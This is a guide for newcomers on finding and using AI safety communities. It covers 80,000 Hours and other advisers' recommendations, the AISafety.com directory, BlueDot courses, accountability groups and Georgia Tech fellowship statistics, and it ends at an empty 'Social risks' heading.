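# Joining AI safety communities as a newcomer

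## What newcomers are advised to do, and why

AI safety is the field that works to reduce the risks from advanced AI systems through technical research, policy work and public campaigning. It has no standard training that leads reliably to a job, as medical school does in medicine. People who want to work in the field mostly get into it through short courses, fellowships and contact with one another. Most published advice to newcomers includes joining an AI safety group, which is a local, university or online community whose members study, discuss or work on reducing these risks.

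### Who gives the advice

The best-known adviser is probably 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. In 2011 it helped to launch effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most. Many of them came to see AI as one of their top priorities, and many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism groups. 80,000 Hours' *Meet people*, as the page stood in August 2026, first suggests going to an Effective Altruism Global conference. It also especially recommends university groups to students, and refers anyone looking for a group nearby to the directory of communities at AISafety.com.

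Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains the directory, goes further and recommends "joining a few" in *In-person AI safety communities* (version of 30 March 2026). AISafety.info, where a team of specialists and volunteers explains AI risk to the public, suggests in *Join a community* (undated, online in May 2026) that people with no AI safety group within reach try a local effective altruism group or a group of rationalists, the community devoted to better reasoning that gathers around the forum LessWrong. Its older page *What are some simple things I can do to contribute* (online in November 2025) adds that readers can start a group of their own.

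Individuals have also written guides for newcomers. Marius Hobbhahn's *AI safety starter pack* (2022) includes finding others among its few tips for getting started. In *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment* (2022), a former data scientist with about 75 hours in the field recommends working with people near one's own level. A practitioner in Christchurch, New Zealand, writes that "[l]earning alone sucks" in *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, which was online in August 2026.

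These advisers agree that newcomers should seek out others in the field, but disagree on the order of steps. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *How to network towards a more fulfilling career* (August 2026 version), advises newcomers to take a course with BlueDot Impact before joining its Slack workspace and going to its events. BlueDot runs multi-week online courses on AI safety and governance, with guided discussion. *AI safety manual*, a beginner's guide from early 2026, lists several communities but leaves them out of its closing plan, which is to work through a technical curriculum, pick an interesting problem and start on it with the AI model Claude, then apply for research fellowships.

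Employers make similar recommendations. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should build their skills. The six programmes that came up repeatedly were all courses or fellowships, with BlueDot's courses first. No local group was among them, but the question was about skills, and a group could be useful for other reasons.

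A research fellowship is a selective programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The two that newcomers hear about most are MATS, which is full-time and paid, and SPAR, which is part-time, remote and unpaid. Kairos, a nonprofit that began work in mid-2024, runs SPAR. It reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to offer well over 500 places, or roughly one for every ten to twelve applications. Many groups, by contrast, accept anyone who turns up, so joining one is one of the few things a newcomer can do this week without competing for a place.

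Kairos also supports the student groups themselves. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) explains that Kairos took over the funding of university group organisers from Open Philanthropy, the large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which has since committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Insiders call this kind of work field-building, which means bringing more people into AI safety and preparing them for it.

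### The kinds of community

City groups vary widely in how often they meet. According to Alignment Ecosystem Development, Sydney's group meets weekly, Frankfurt's fortnightly and Tokyo's study group monthly, so a typical week may include one evening meetup or none. AISafety.info describes weekly meetups where members socialise, hear talks or work through material together, though that frequency seems optimistic.

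University groups schedule more activities, at least during term. Newcomers usually join through an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks and is usually unpaid. MAIA, the student group at MIT, has more than 300 active members and runs an eight-week course at two hours a week. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes the summer 2026 edition, in which participants meet in small sections with an experienced teaching assistant and have no work to do between meetings. Full membership of MAIA requires a further application that takes about an hour, but the mailing list is open to anyone. Each semester the group also holds weekend retreats with its Harvard counterpart, where past participants have replicated papers and built small language-model components from scratch.

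The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech centres its week on a general meeting. It has hosted a speaker from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, and a night when students built demonstrations of AI misuse. It has also planned tabletop wargames and office hours for career advice. *Get Involved*, another American student group's programme for autumn 2025, was lighter. It offered a one-hour discussion of a video or article every other Tuesday, and a weekly reading group for those who applied.

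Most online groups use Slack or Discord, chat services that divide conversation into channels by topic. The largest is the AI Alignment Slack, which Alignment Ecosystem Development describes as having channels for general topics, specific fields and local groups. Members choose how much to take part. Some read for ten minutes a week, while others ask a question, answer two and join a call, such as the AISafety.com Reading Group's fortnightly discussion of a paper or essay. BlueDot Impact keeps a video room permanently open for times when the channels are quiet. *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* (2026) invites its alumni and current students to drop in whenever they like, because the organisers expect someone in some time zone to be around.

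Forums are slower and more public. LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the more technical AI Alignment Forum carry essays and research notes with long comment threads. Members read, comment and occasionally post. Hobbhahn suggests setting a daily alarm to skim the headlines, with no obligation to read the articles. Someone who only reads will learn about the field, but other members won't get to know them. 80,000 Hours says that newcomers to online communities in general have to take some initiative to become visible, for instance by writing a helpful post or a thoughtful comment.

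A co-working space is an office shared by people from different organisations, who socialise mostly over lunch. In *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, the practitioner from Christchurch recommends emailing the operations person to explain your interest and ask to visit; people get a yes much more often than a no. Visitors should bring something they are working on, such as a paper they are trying to replicate, so that they have specific questions and don't wander around taking up researchers' time. A co-working space is therefore a poor first stop for someone who hasn't started working on anything yet.

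Campaign groups ask newcomers to act more than to study. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, sorts its requests by the time a volunteer has: five minutes to share posts, an hour to hand out flyers or write letters, five hours for a protest or a meeting with a politician, and up to five days a week for strategy. New members start with a welcome meeting or a local social event. PauseAI UK also holds a monthly online meeting, open to people with no experience of organising, where the leaders go through plans and local groups report on theirs. These groups probably suit people who want to act within days better than people who want to learn how language models work.

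### How a group is supposed to help

Advisers mention roughly five benefits: motivation, accountability, collaborators, information about openings, and relief from isolation. Very little of the support for them is data.

Motivation is the most fully explained reason for joining a community. Todd argues in 80,000 Hours' career guide that the people around us set the behaviour we see as normal, so that someone who spends time with productive people picks up productive habits. On this account, reading alignment papers after work seems more normal to someone whose friends do it too. He cites the social scientists Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who found that a person is 15% more likely to be happy if a friend becomes happier, and 10% more likely if a friend of a friend does. But Todd finds the effect implausibly large, suspects a flaw in the analysis and trusts only its direction. The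 finding is also about happiness, and he extends it to enthusiasm for technical reading only by analogy. AISafety.info asserts without explanation that friends in the community will help a newcomer stay motivated.

The case for accountability rests on personal experience. Looking back on his own start, Hobbhahn writes that half-conscious thoughts held him up, not a lack of money or materials. He felt that he was not up to so important a problem, or that he should begin only when he could do it properly, with full focus, so he kept putting it off. Working with others, he says, creates "positive accountability". He does not say how, but one explanation that fits his story is that it is harder to keep waiting for the perfect moment when other people expect work from you by a set date. That would also explain why a small group with a schedule might do more than a chat server with thousands of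 members who expect nothing of one another. Some newcomers therefore form accountability groups, small sets of people who tell one another their goals and report regularly on whether they met them.

The argument for finding collaborators comes from economics. Todd says that people who specialise and share fixed costs can produce more together than they would separately, which economists call gains from trade. If they also share an aim, they don't even need to track who owes whom. When two people both want less risk from AI, each gains by helping the other. This argument is sound for people who already have something to contribute, but two beginners cannot divide work that neither can do yet. *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment*, by a former data scientist, makes a more modest claim that suits beginners better: peers give practice in collaborating, expose one another to ideas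 and help when someone gets stuck. The hard part, in the writer's view, is finding people at the same level at the same time.

Some of this is out of date. In 2022 a learner stuck on a piece of code needed a patient friend, but in 2026 a coding model is usually enough. The plan in *AI safety manual* pairs the beginner with Claude where the older guides suggested a study partner. Getting help when stuck therefore seems a weaker reason to join a group than it was, but a model is a much less obvious substitute for someone who notices when a member stops coming.

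Information about job openings is the benefit most clearly linked to a career. Todd argues that connections provide personal, up-to-date information that isn't published, including news of unadvertised jobs. The Christchurch practitioner agrees that people in AI safety are more likely to find jobs through people than through job boards. After initially being rejected from BlueDot's course, the practitioner taught BlueDot's material at a university, and BlueDot then hired them. This story supports narrower advice than "join a group", because the teaching was visible proof of commitment that attendance alone would not have provided.

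In its 2025–2026 retrospective, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative estimates that its leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations with newcomers a week. They do this because reading and talks are rarely enough to change someone's career plans. One student, Parv, met an organiser at a dinner and was helping to run the group within about a week. He later did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. The organisers present this as one of three major successes from such conversations. At four a week, the leaders would hold more than a hundred conversations in an academic year, so these three are the best outcomes and don't show what usually happens.

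Relief from isolation is the easiest reason for joining to explain. People who worry about a problem that their friends and family do not take seriously may want to meet others who do. Hobbhahn tells readers who feel emotionally stuck to ask others about their experiences, since they are not the only ones struggling. None of these advisers measures whether joining relieves isolation, but a newcomer may hardly need that evidence, because two or three meetings will show whether they enjoy the company.

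### Limits that the advisers state themselves

Most of the advisers are insiders. 80,000 Hours counts itself as part of both the AI safety and effective altruism communities, Alignment Ecosystem Development lists its own Discord server in its directory, and the Christchurch practitioner now facilitates BlueDot courses. Joining also worked out for the advisers. Even so, several are candid about the drawbacks.

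80,000 Hours tells readers that they can have a large impact without joining any community, that every community has downsides, and that ties to several help guard against echo chambers. It adds that some people may agree with the ideas but not want to talk about existential risk all the time, or may not get on with the people they meet. Its earlier chapter on the subject, *One of the most powerful ways to improve your career*, online in November 2025, was more specific about effective altruism. It said that some members find the community stressful because the constant push to do more good can feel "totalising", and that others dislike how tight-knit it is. It also acknowledged the controversy that followed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The 2026 chapter on the same subject is briefer, saying that every community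 has major weaknesses, "not to mention drama".

*(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment* warns against engaging too much or too early. Its writer describes this as a personal way to fail, and found that the forum alone could be overwhelming. This conflicts somewhat with advice to join a few communities at once. A newcomer with three hours a week who joins four Discord servers, a reading group and a forum can spend all three hours keeping up with other people's conversations.

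For a bad fit, Todd recommends trying a couple of events in each of several communities, getting more involved in at least one, and staying a member of more than one. He says that belonging to more than one helps people see each community more objectively and makes it easier to leave one that stops being supportive.

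## Finding and choosing a group with the AISafety.com directory

Newcomers who take this advice will probably start with the directory of communities at AISafety.com, since 80,000 Hours sends them there. Its entries are short and some are out of date, so it is much more useful for finding groups that might exist nearby than for judging which ones are worth attending every week.

### History and upkeep

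Alignment Ecosystem Development, whose volunteers build online tools for the field, started the list in 2022 as a shared document at aisafety.community. Anyone with an account on the document's software was supposed to be able to add a group or rewrite a description, but the first visitors could not save their edits. plex, the pseudonymous co-author of the announcement, later reported that the list had grown to 49 online communities and 12 student groups.

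The list then became part of AISafety.com, a site that also covers courses, jobs, events and funders. Søren Elverlin, who owns the project, paid for much of it himself. The team later added an interactive map of in-person groups, which by then numbered just over 100.

Lists like this go out of date quickly, so Bryce Robertson, who helps run the site, has published an update schedule. The team plans to review the whole communities list every three months and may also ask organisers for updates every six months. It makes corrections whenever someone sends them in, and it checks for new events twice a week. Even if the volunteers keep to this schedule, the directory could still list a group as active for up to three months after it has folded.

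### What the directory holds

Each entry has a name, a one- or two-sentence description and three fields. Platform is where members meet, such as Slack, Discord, Telegram or "Local" (in person). Activity level runs from very active to inactive. Focus shows whether a group is mainly about AI safety or, like LessWrong, covers it among other topics.

Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities* has 218 entries in a copy stored on 2 May 2026, 154 of them with a local presence. The maintainers rate 73 as very active, 103 as active, 25 as semi-active and 17 as inactive. AI safety is the main focus of 184. These counts may date from somewhat before May, because the May copy lacks Frankfurt's group, which appears in another copy last updated on 30 March.

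Most of the directory's growth since its early days has come from local groups. It listed 49 online communities then and has 64 entries with no local presence now. The local groups include student societies in Nsukka, Bogotá and Hanoi, a coworking space in Belgrade, and a house in Blackpool that gives free board to people working towards a pause in AI development.

### What the entries leave out

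The directory has no field for size, quality, cost or how much a newcomer needs to know. AISafety.com does give the entry bar and cost for events and training programmes, as *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* explains, but not for communities. Some descriptions contain hints about who a group is for. One Facebook group, AI Safety Discussion, is mainly for people with machine learning experience or who already know the field, and has a sister group open to everyone. BlueDot's Slack workspace is by invitation only.

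The activity ratings are also less informative than they look, because the page doesn't define them and they don't track how often a group meets. AI Safety Tokyo, which has a monthly study group, and AI Safety Berlin, which usually holds one event a month, are both rated "very active". The student group in Bergen, Norway, meets weekly but is rated only "active". The label alone is therefore a poor reason for a newcomer to choose a "very active" group over an "active" one.

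The most important thing to find out about a group is whether it still meets, and this is where the directory is weakest. The maintainers rate 19 of the 22 entries marked "no website" as active or very active, but an outsider can't easily check this. One of the 22 appears to be a duplicate, because the student group at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, India, is listed twice under different names. According to its entry, AI Safety Uppsala is inactive because its original organiser ran out of time. Many student groups probably also depend on one or two people, who will leave when they graduate.

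Other lists sometimes contradict the directory. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) lists American universities that lack a group, including the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and Ohio State. All three have entries in the May copy of the directory, which marks the first two groups as semi-active and Ohio State's as active, but with no website. Perhaps these groups have shut down, or perhaps Chin and Rodskog didn't count them as groups. Either way, a student at Ohio State can't count on finding one.

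The Dutch listings are similarly unclear. The May copy rates the groups in Eindhoven and Delft as active, but in December 2026 Safe AI Netherlands' *Over ons* advertised for paid teams to start what it called new chapters in both cities and The Hague. The older groups may still be running alongside this effort, but a newcomer would have to message them to find out.

The directory also omits some existing groups. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia, for example, is not in the May copy, but its own site advertised an interest meeting on 26 August 2026 and a 6 September deadline for its introductory fellowships. Dates like these are much better evidence of whether a group is active than an activity rating. If a group's site or calendar lists an event in the next few weeks, the group is almost certainly active. If the latest event was a year ago, it's worth sending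 one email but not following up.

### Choosing by place, time, level and aim

It makes sense to start with location, because someone who lives in one city can skip nearly all of the 154 local entries and look closely at the two or three that remain. Searching by city name works better than relying on the "Local" label, since AI Safety Poland is listed only as a Facebook group and a Montreal meetup only as "Other". National networks, such as Safe AI Germany or the Dutch Network for AI Safety, may know of groups that are missing from the directory.

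The next step is to check that each remaining group still meets, then compare its schedule with the hours available. A monthly study group takes one evening a month, while an introductory fellowship meets weekly and requires regular attendance to be worthwhile. Someone with unpredictable working hours may be better off with the monthly group, even if the fellowship would teach them more.

A group's level is harder to judge from outside. AI Safety Tokyo aims to keep attendees up to date with the research literature, so a complete beginner would probably find some evenings difficult. Groups that mention an introductory fellowship or course expect beginners. If the description doesn't indicate the level, the quickest way to find out is to ask an organiser what a typical newcomer had read before their first meeting.

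Aim matters most for online groups, where place no longer narrows the choice. The table gives some examples from the May copy.

| Aim | Group | Where it meets | What members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | AI Safety Global Society | Slack | Technical training programmes, workshops, talks |
| Research | Mech Interp Discord | Discord | Joint projects with regular check-ins, reading groups |
| Research | Alignment Jams | Discord | Take part in research hackathons run by Apart Research |
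| Policy | AI Governance & Safety Canada | In person, Slack | Work across Canada on AI policy, open to everyone |
| Campaigning | PauseAI | In person, Discord and others | Press leaders to agree on a pause |
| Campaigning | Torchbearer Community | Discord | Contact legislators |

Someone who doesn't yet know their aim can join the AI Alignment Slack, which has channels for most of these aims. The Slack has thousands of members, according to AISafety.com's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*. The site also lists advisers who offer free one-to-one calls, which could help a newcomer work out what interests them without trying several groups first.

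### Two worked examples

A second-year student at the University of Toronto who has three free hours a week and wants to learn the basics would find three plausible local entries in the directory, all rated very active. The Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative runs introductory fellowships and works on governance and technical research. Toronto AI Safety holds informal presentations, debates and coding sessions for people across the city. Trajectory Labs is a downtown coworking space that also hosts events.

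The student group is the natural first choice for a beginner on campus, but they may find it too late to apply that term. At the University of Virginia, the application deadline came only eleven days after the interest meeting. If Toronto works similarly, a student who discovers the group in October has missed the autumn intake. They could then go to a Toronto AI Safety evening, join the student group's Discord and apply next term. They don't need a coworking space until they have a project. If the fellowship leaves them more interested in law than in coding, they could join AI Governance & Safety Canada, which is open to anyone.

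A 40-year-old software engineer in Perth, Western Australia, might have a family and about five hours a week to spare. Every Australian city group in the May copy is thousands of kilometres away, in the east of the country. A Facebook discussion group for Australia and New Zealand is free to join, but it is unlikely to fill five hours a week.

An online course with other participants would suit this engineer better. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours, either over six days or at five hours a week for six weeks, according to its page in late November 2026. Each week, participants read and write for two to three hours, then meet about eight peers on Zoom for two hours. BlueDot runs groups across many time zones and matches people by availability, which matters a great deal for someone in Perth. Participants need a basic grasp of how language models are trained,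 and BlueDot offers a two-hour course to those who lack it. Afterwards, the engineer can use BlueDot's Slack.

The engineer might also try the Mech Interp Discord. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, and it suits people who like taking software apart. The server's project check-ins would give them something to attend regularly. It would make sense to finish the course before joining, because five hours a week isn't enough for both.

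If BlueDot turns the engineer down, one fallback is an unofficial reading group. Dillan, who has a non-technical background, advertised one in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum* for the week of 31 August 2026. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The plan was for two Zoom groups, each meeting for an hour a day and covering one unit of the course at a time. They were to start at 18:00 and 19:30 British time, which is 1:00 and 2:30 a.m. in Perth, so the engineer might find both impractical.

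### Local groups or BlueDot

The engineer has little choice but to go online. The student in Toronto can choose between a local group and an online one, and field-builders disagree about how much that choice matters. People who want to start a local course are often told to send everyone to BlueDot instead. In 2025, organisers of local groups publicly argued against this advice.

Their most concrete complaint was that courses had too few places. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 47% of applicants to its governance course, 28% to its alignment course and 27% to its course on the economics of AI. It was accepting more, perhaps 60 to 70%, to a five-day introduction. The long courses started only about every three months, so anyone who missed a deadline had to wait. AI Safety Hungary's online course took in people from around the world who had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected.

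The organisers also argued that some help has to be local. Someone who knows Brussels can introduce a newcomer to the right people there, which a course leader on Zoom usually can't. The research organisation Timaeus came about partly because its founders had a shared office in Amsterdam where they could work together and talk in the evenings. New groups also train their own organisers, who go on to start other things. BlueDot, for example, grew out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge.

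One researcher replied that AI safety, apart from governance, isn't a local problem, since a paper on interpretability is the same in Budapest as in Berkeley. On this view, field-builders should look for work that nobody is doing rather than copy an existing organisation in a new city. Informal groups can meet the need for company, and people should point curious friends to the best course available, which is probably not the one run by undergraduates.

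The researcher's objection seems right about the reading but wrong about most of the rest. Newcomers join a group mainly for people who will notice them and tell them things, since the syllabus is free online. An informal group may provide that perfectly well, but someone still has to run it. The objection has more force for an organiser or funder deciding where to put money than for a student deciding where to spend an evening. Local groups will also vary enormously in quality, because a group at a leading university or in a capital city has experts to invite and many others don't.

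The wait may be less of a problem now that BlueDot's technical course takes six days or six weeks, since its alignment course used to take twelve weeks. But BlueDot still turns away more than half of applicants to its introductory strategy course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, online in June 2026. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications and accepted others with modest titles. It looks for people who are already doing something, such as going to events or talking to people in the field. A local group is one of the easiest places to do both, so a few months in one may well improve a newcomer's chances of getting into BlueDot.

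BlueDot Impact lets anyone teach its curricula without asking permission, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't pass the course off as BlueDot's own (*Running versions of our courses 2026*, 2026). It may even pay for a venue, snacks or a stipend if the participants are promising. A student society can therefore teach the same material as BlueDot. The versions differ in who leads the discussions, how carefully participants are chosen, and whether they get access to BlueDot's Slack and career support. Taking a local version does not guarantee a place on the official one.

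Some courses combine the two models. In AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), local groups recruit participants and can hold meetups, while a central team handles applications and scheduling. Its winter 2026 course had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, and people with no local group could apply directly. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* reports average satisfaction of 9.5 out of 10 in earlier rounds, but only 54% of participants finished. If the ratings came mostly from finishers, they are little help in explaining why the others left. A newcomer choosing a course like this should probably think less about who runs it than about whether they are likely to finish it.

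For the Toronto student, the answer is to take the local fellowship first and apply to BlueDot later if they want more.

### Where no group exists

Many students have no local fellowship to take. By Chin and Rodskog's count, only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group in July 2026. Even among the top 30, the universities without one had a total of about 200,000 students. The count depends on what qualifies as a group, as the disagreement over Ohio State suggests, but it would take many borderline cases to change the overall conclusion.

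AISafety.info suggests a local effective altruism or rationalist group, which is the option that takes the least work. Someone who would rather have a group about AI safety can start a very small one. The BlueDot curricula come with discussion documents and facilitator guides, so three friends or colleagues and a free room are enough. When Landes (2026) first set out the rules in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, an experienced facilitator could also be paid to lead an official BlueDot cohort locally, provided enough local applicants got through the usual selection. The version on BlueDot's blog no longer mentions this option.

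Joining AI Safety Collab as a local organiser takes more effort. ENAIS estimates two to ten hours a week during recruitment, then at most three once the course begins. Someone with a job can manage that, and the organiser gets to know everyone nearby who was interested enough to apply.

Founding a lasting university group is harder. Chin and Rodskog, who each started one, say the main difficulties are the time organising takes, especially early on, and the fear of speaking in public and becoming "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. They argue that many universities have people who could found a group but have never considered it or don't know that help is available. Until now, groups have tended to form only when a student learned about AI safety without one, heard about the available funding and was willing to go first.

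Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for such students. It begins with a 20-minute call that needs no preparation. Promising students then get help finding co-founders, building a website, planning the first term and applying to Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for group organisers. For some groups, the team or its volunteers will do part of the organising. The initiative began with American universities but accepts enquiries from anywhere.

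Pathfinder offers mentorship and money for expenses to student organisers around the world. Its application takes about an hour and includes recorded answers to two short questions. The deadline for autumn 2026 was 28 July, before most students were back on campus, so anyone who wants to start a group at the beginning of an academic year needs to begin planning in the spring.

A newcomer who has known about the field for a month is probably better off running a four-person reading group for six weeks than founding a society. A reading group takes little effort and shows whether anyone else on campus cares and whether the organiser enjoys running it.

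## Getting motivation, accountability and collaborators from a group

Most people who join a group drift away, so joining does little for them. In 2024–25 the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech ran its introductory fellowship for 16 cohorts of six to eight people. Yixiong and Parv estimate in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that fewer than 20% of these fellows became engaged members, although more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship. What a newcomer does during and after the fellowship therefore probably matters more than which group they chose.

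### The steps after joining

A newcomer's introduction to a group should include a specific aim. Someone who writes "I'm new and interested in AI safety" gives other members nothing to reply to. If they write that they use Python at work, have four hours a week and want to replicate an interpretability paper by March, an organiser can suggest a course and anyone at the same stage can offer to join in. Talks are a good place to do this in person. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had a median in-person attendance of about 45 at its talks in spring 2026, and its organisers find them a low-stakes setting for newcomers to come up and ask questions. An introduction should lead to a reply from a person and the date of an event to attend. If the organisers ignore two messages over a fortnight, it's time to try another group.

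The next step is the introductory fellowship, or a reading group if the fellowship is full. Newcomers should learn enough vocabulary to follow a talk and meet a handful of people they see every week. Ishan Khire went to one general meeting in his first year at Georgia Tech, took the six-week fellowship and made connections that led to research with a computing professor. "It was helpful to have an accountability group to discuss current issues," he told Georgia Tech's news service in April 2026. His project, predicting the structure of proteins, was not closely related to AI safety, but he stayed with the group and co-wrote its latest retrospective.

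By about the third week, it makes sense for a newcomer to ask an organiser for a one-to-one talk. It helps to bring a decision, such as whether to take a machine learning class or a policy internship. The aim is to leave with a person to contact, an opening to apply for or a reason to change plans. These talks can be very informal. One Georgia Tech member, Andrew, joined through a friend and a chat over pizza. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science, met two organisers who wanted to hear about his research. They kept talking, and he has since gone through MATS and is starting an organisation. He also recruits undergraduates from the group for his projects, so a newcomer who talks to someone like him could find a mentor.

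Around the middle of the course, newcomers should look for one or two people at their own level. By then it's clear who still comes and does the reading, and those people are the most likely to turn up for anything else. Newcomers should keep their expectations modest. Georgia Tech's reading group for graduate students averaged about eight people, five of them regulars, and produced one research project.

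A first project should be small, produce something that a stranger can read or run in ten minutes, and have a deadline, ideally one that somebody outside the group has set. In 2025 the Georgia Tech group chose about 12 members to answer the US government's requests for comment on its AI plans. They wrote the responses in about three weeks of what Yixiong and Parv call "panicked meetings", and the effort grew into a governance working group. Hackathons, where teams build something in a day or two, also keep projects small and set a deadline. About half of the people who submitted work to the Georgia Tech group's hackathon track went on to take the fellowship or become engaged members, though people who finish a hackathon entry are already keener than most.

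Newcomers can then use that piece of work in applications for research fellowships and jobs. They should expect rejections, since the Georgia Tech organisers say that people who have just finished the introductory course generally aren't ready for programmes like MATS. An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's post, estimated that doing a first research project with a student group can save about a year in getting a job, but thought the whole process probably still takes a very junior student three years or more.

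A newcomer can judge a group after one term. If by then nobody would notice their absence, they have met no one they want to work with, and they have heard of no opening they couldn't have found alone, they should stop going and spend the evening on a course or project. They can still stay on the mailing list. Liking the people is a good enough reason to keep attending.

### How an accountability group works

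A newcomer who can't find a project partner may still find people to be accountable to. In *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)*, McDougall (2022) invited people who wanted to work in AI safety but weren't yet doing so to join a Slack group that September. He had just spent a summer at a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley with people who cared about the subject, and he hoped to recreate some of that motivation online.

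Members were to post a short update about once a fortnight on what they had done, such as chapters read, posts written, progress on a project or applications sent. Weekly calls were optional. Once more than about six people had joined, McDougall planned to divide them into smaller groups for personal check-ins, but written updates would still go to everyone. The home page of the AI Safety Accountability Programme links to a directory of members, which shows what each is learning and what kind of accountability they prefer, and to a table of the small groups. People are asked to check with a group's members before joining, because the members may not want the group to grow.

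McDougall wanted to keep groups small because he thought people in larger ones tend to feel less accountable. He also thought small groups give each person more support and a stronger sense of community, though he offered no data.

The programme has effectively ended. By April 2024 McDougall had added a note to his post calling it a mostly unsuccessful experiment and saying that the group was no longer very active. The home page still has a joining link, so a newcomer could sign up to an inactive Slack group. He gives two reasons: members lacked a single shared focus, which Slack groups for a particular software library or course have, and he had designed the group from the top down instead of letting its members shape it. McDougall later founded ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety skills.

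A shared course doesn't seem to be enough either. Georgia Tech built accountability groups around ARENA's material, starting in March 2025 with eight people, most of whom planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. Attendance at the online meetings was a problem from the start. About 40 people took part in the later cohorts, which offered mentorship only on request, and 2 of them (5%) still work with the group. The organisers concluded that a demanding curriculum needs more contact, and have closed the cohorts. The 5% is hard to read as a success, although it is a harsh measure, because someone who finished every exercise and then found a job elsewhere would count as a loss.

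A group of three or four people would avoid most of these problems by working through the same material and holding a half-hour call at a fixed time each week. Each person says what they finished and what they will finish next, and someone messages anyone who misses the call. After six weeks, they decide whether to continue. They should also show one another drafts because, as one commenter told McDougall, people can keep their promises even when the whole plan is wrong, and an outsider may spot that in minutes.

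### Georgia Tech's figures for 2025–26

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published unusually detailed figures for its technical and policy introductory fellowships. The acceptance rates and yearly totals in the table are calculated from its counts.

| Fellowship | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted for online places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 30 |
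| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 17 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 18 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 10 |
| Whole year | 359 | about 169 | 47% | 75 |

The group accepted about a third of applicants in autumn and more than three quarters in spring, mainly because far fewer people applied in spring. The organisers admit that they missed several great applicants in autumn because they lacked capacity. Anyone a group turns down in autumn therefore has good reason to apply again in spring.

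Technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. If all 169 people accepted started, roughly 100 finished. The organisers now favour in-person cohorts because engagement seems easier to maintain there. They may be right, but these figures don't show it, since policy cohorts had much better retention even though 63% of their places were online, compared with 38% of technical places. Policy participants were also more likely to have already left university, which could explain some of the difference. Testing the organisers' view would require retention figures split by format.

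More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs. The group lists METR, MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and the Horizon fellowship in US policy among their destinations. Fifteen is 9% of the people accepted that year, or 15 to 30% of the group's 50 to 100 active members, but neither percentage is a newcomer's chance of a placement. Parv, for one, was already an organiser the year before, and the group calls 2025–26 an outlier. The organisers also say that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on. People who get placements do pass through this group, but the count doesn't show how many would have got them anyway.

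One-to-one talks probably contributed to some of these placements, but the organisers give some people more attention than others. They advise other groups to focus on a few exceptional people, and they refer such people to openings, recommend them for research projects and send them to workshops. They look for impressive achievements, clear strategic thinking, a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes, and reliability. A beginner can show reliability within a month by coming every week and finishing what they offered to do.

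### Where members drop out

Many of the Georgia Tech fellows stopped doing the readings or stopped coming. A member can spot this problem by the second or third week, when the facilitator spends the session explaining a text the group was supposed to discuss. The simplest remedy is to ask for half an hour of reading at the start of each session, which the Georgia Tech organisers are considering. Otherwise, two members can meet beforehand and read together. The syllabus may also be part of the problem, since the organisers are cutting back on technical papers in favour of strategy and the case for AI safety.

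Research projects failed for a different reason. The organisers suggested ideas, sorted people into teams and did the mentoring themselves. They say that participants and managers both ran short of time, and that people said yes because it was easy, then slacked off. They expect only 2 of the 6 projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Six projects are too few to establish a success rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%.

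It's a warning sign if nobody has anything to show at the second meeting. Before committing to a team, a member can ask how many hours a week everyone has and suggest that each person produce something small in the first week, such as a summary of one paper or a working piece of code. It's then reasonable to continue with whoever did it, even if a team of six shrinks to two.

After the fellowship, people who didn't become organisers had no obvious next step. The organisers tried having them read SPAR's list of projects, pick a few mentors, propose ideas and do a one- to two-week research sprint, and offered to help them contact mentors. None of them pursued a project independently afterwards. The organisers wonder whether this is "a feature, not a bug", since people in AI safety need initiative at some point. That reading seems too generous to the group, because a beginner can have plenty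 of initiative and still not know which next step is sensible.

A newcomer can ask in the first week what last term's participants are doing now. If the organisers can't give any examples, the newcomer should choose their own next step, and a date for it, before the final session. The step can be small, such as attending a short workshop. Georgia Tech has replaced its study cohorts with self-contained workshops of two to three hours, and 22 fellows attended one on AI security.

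### Social risks

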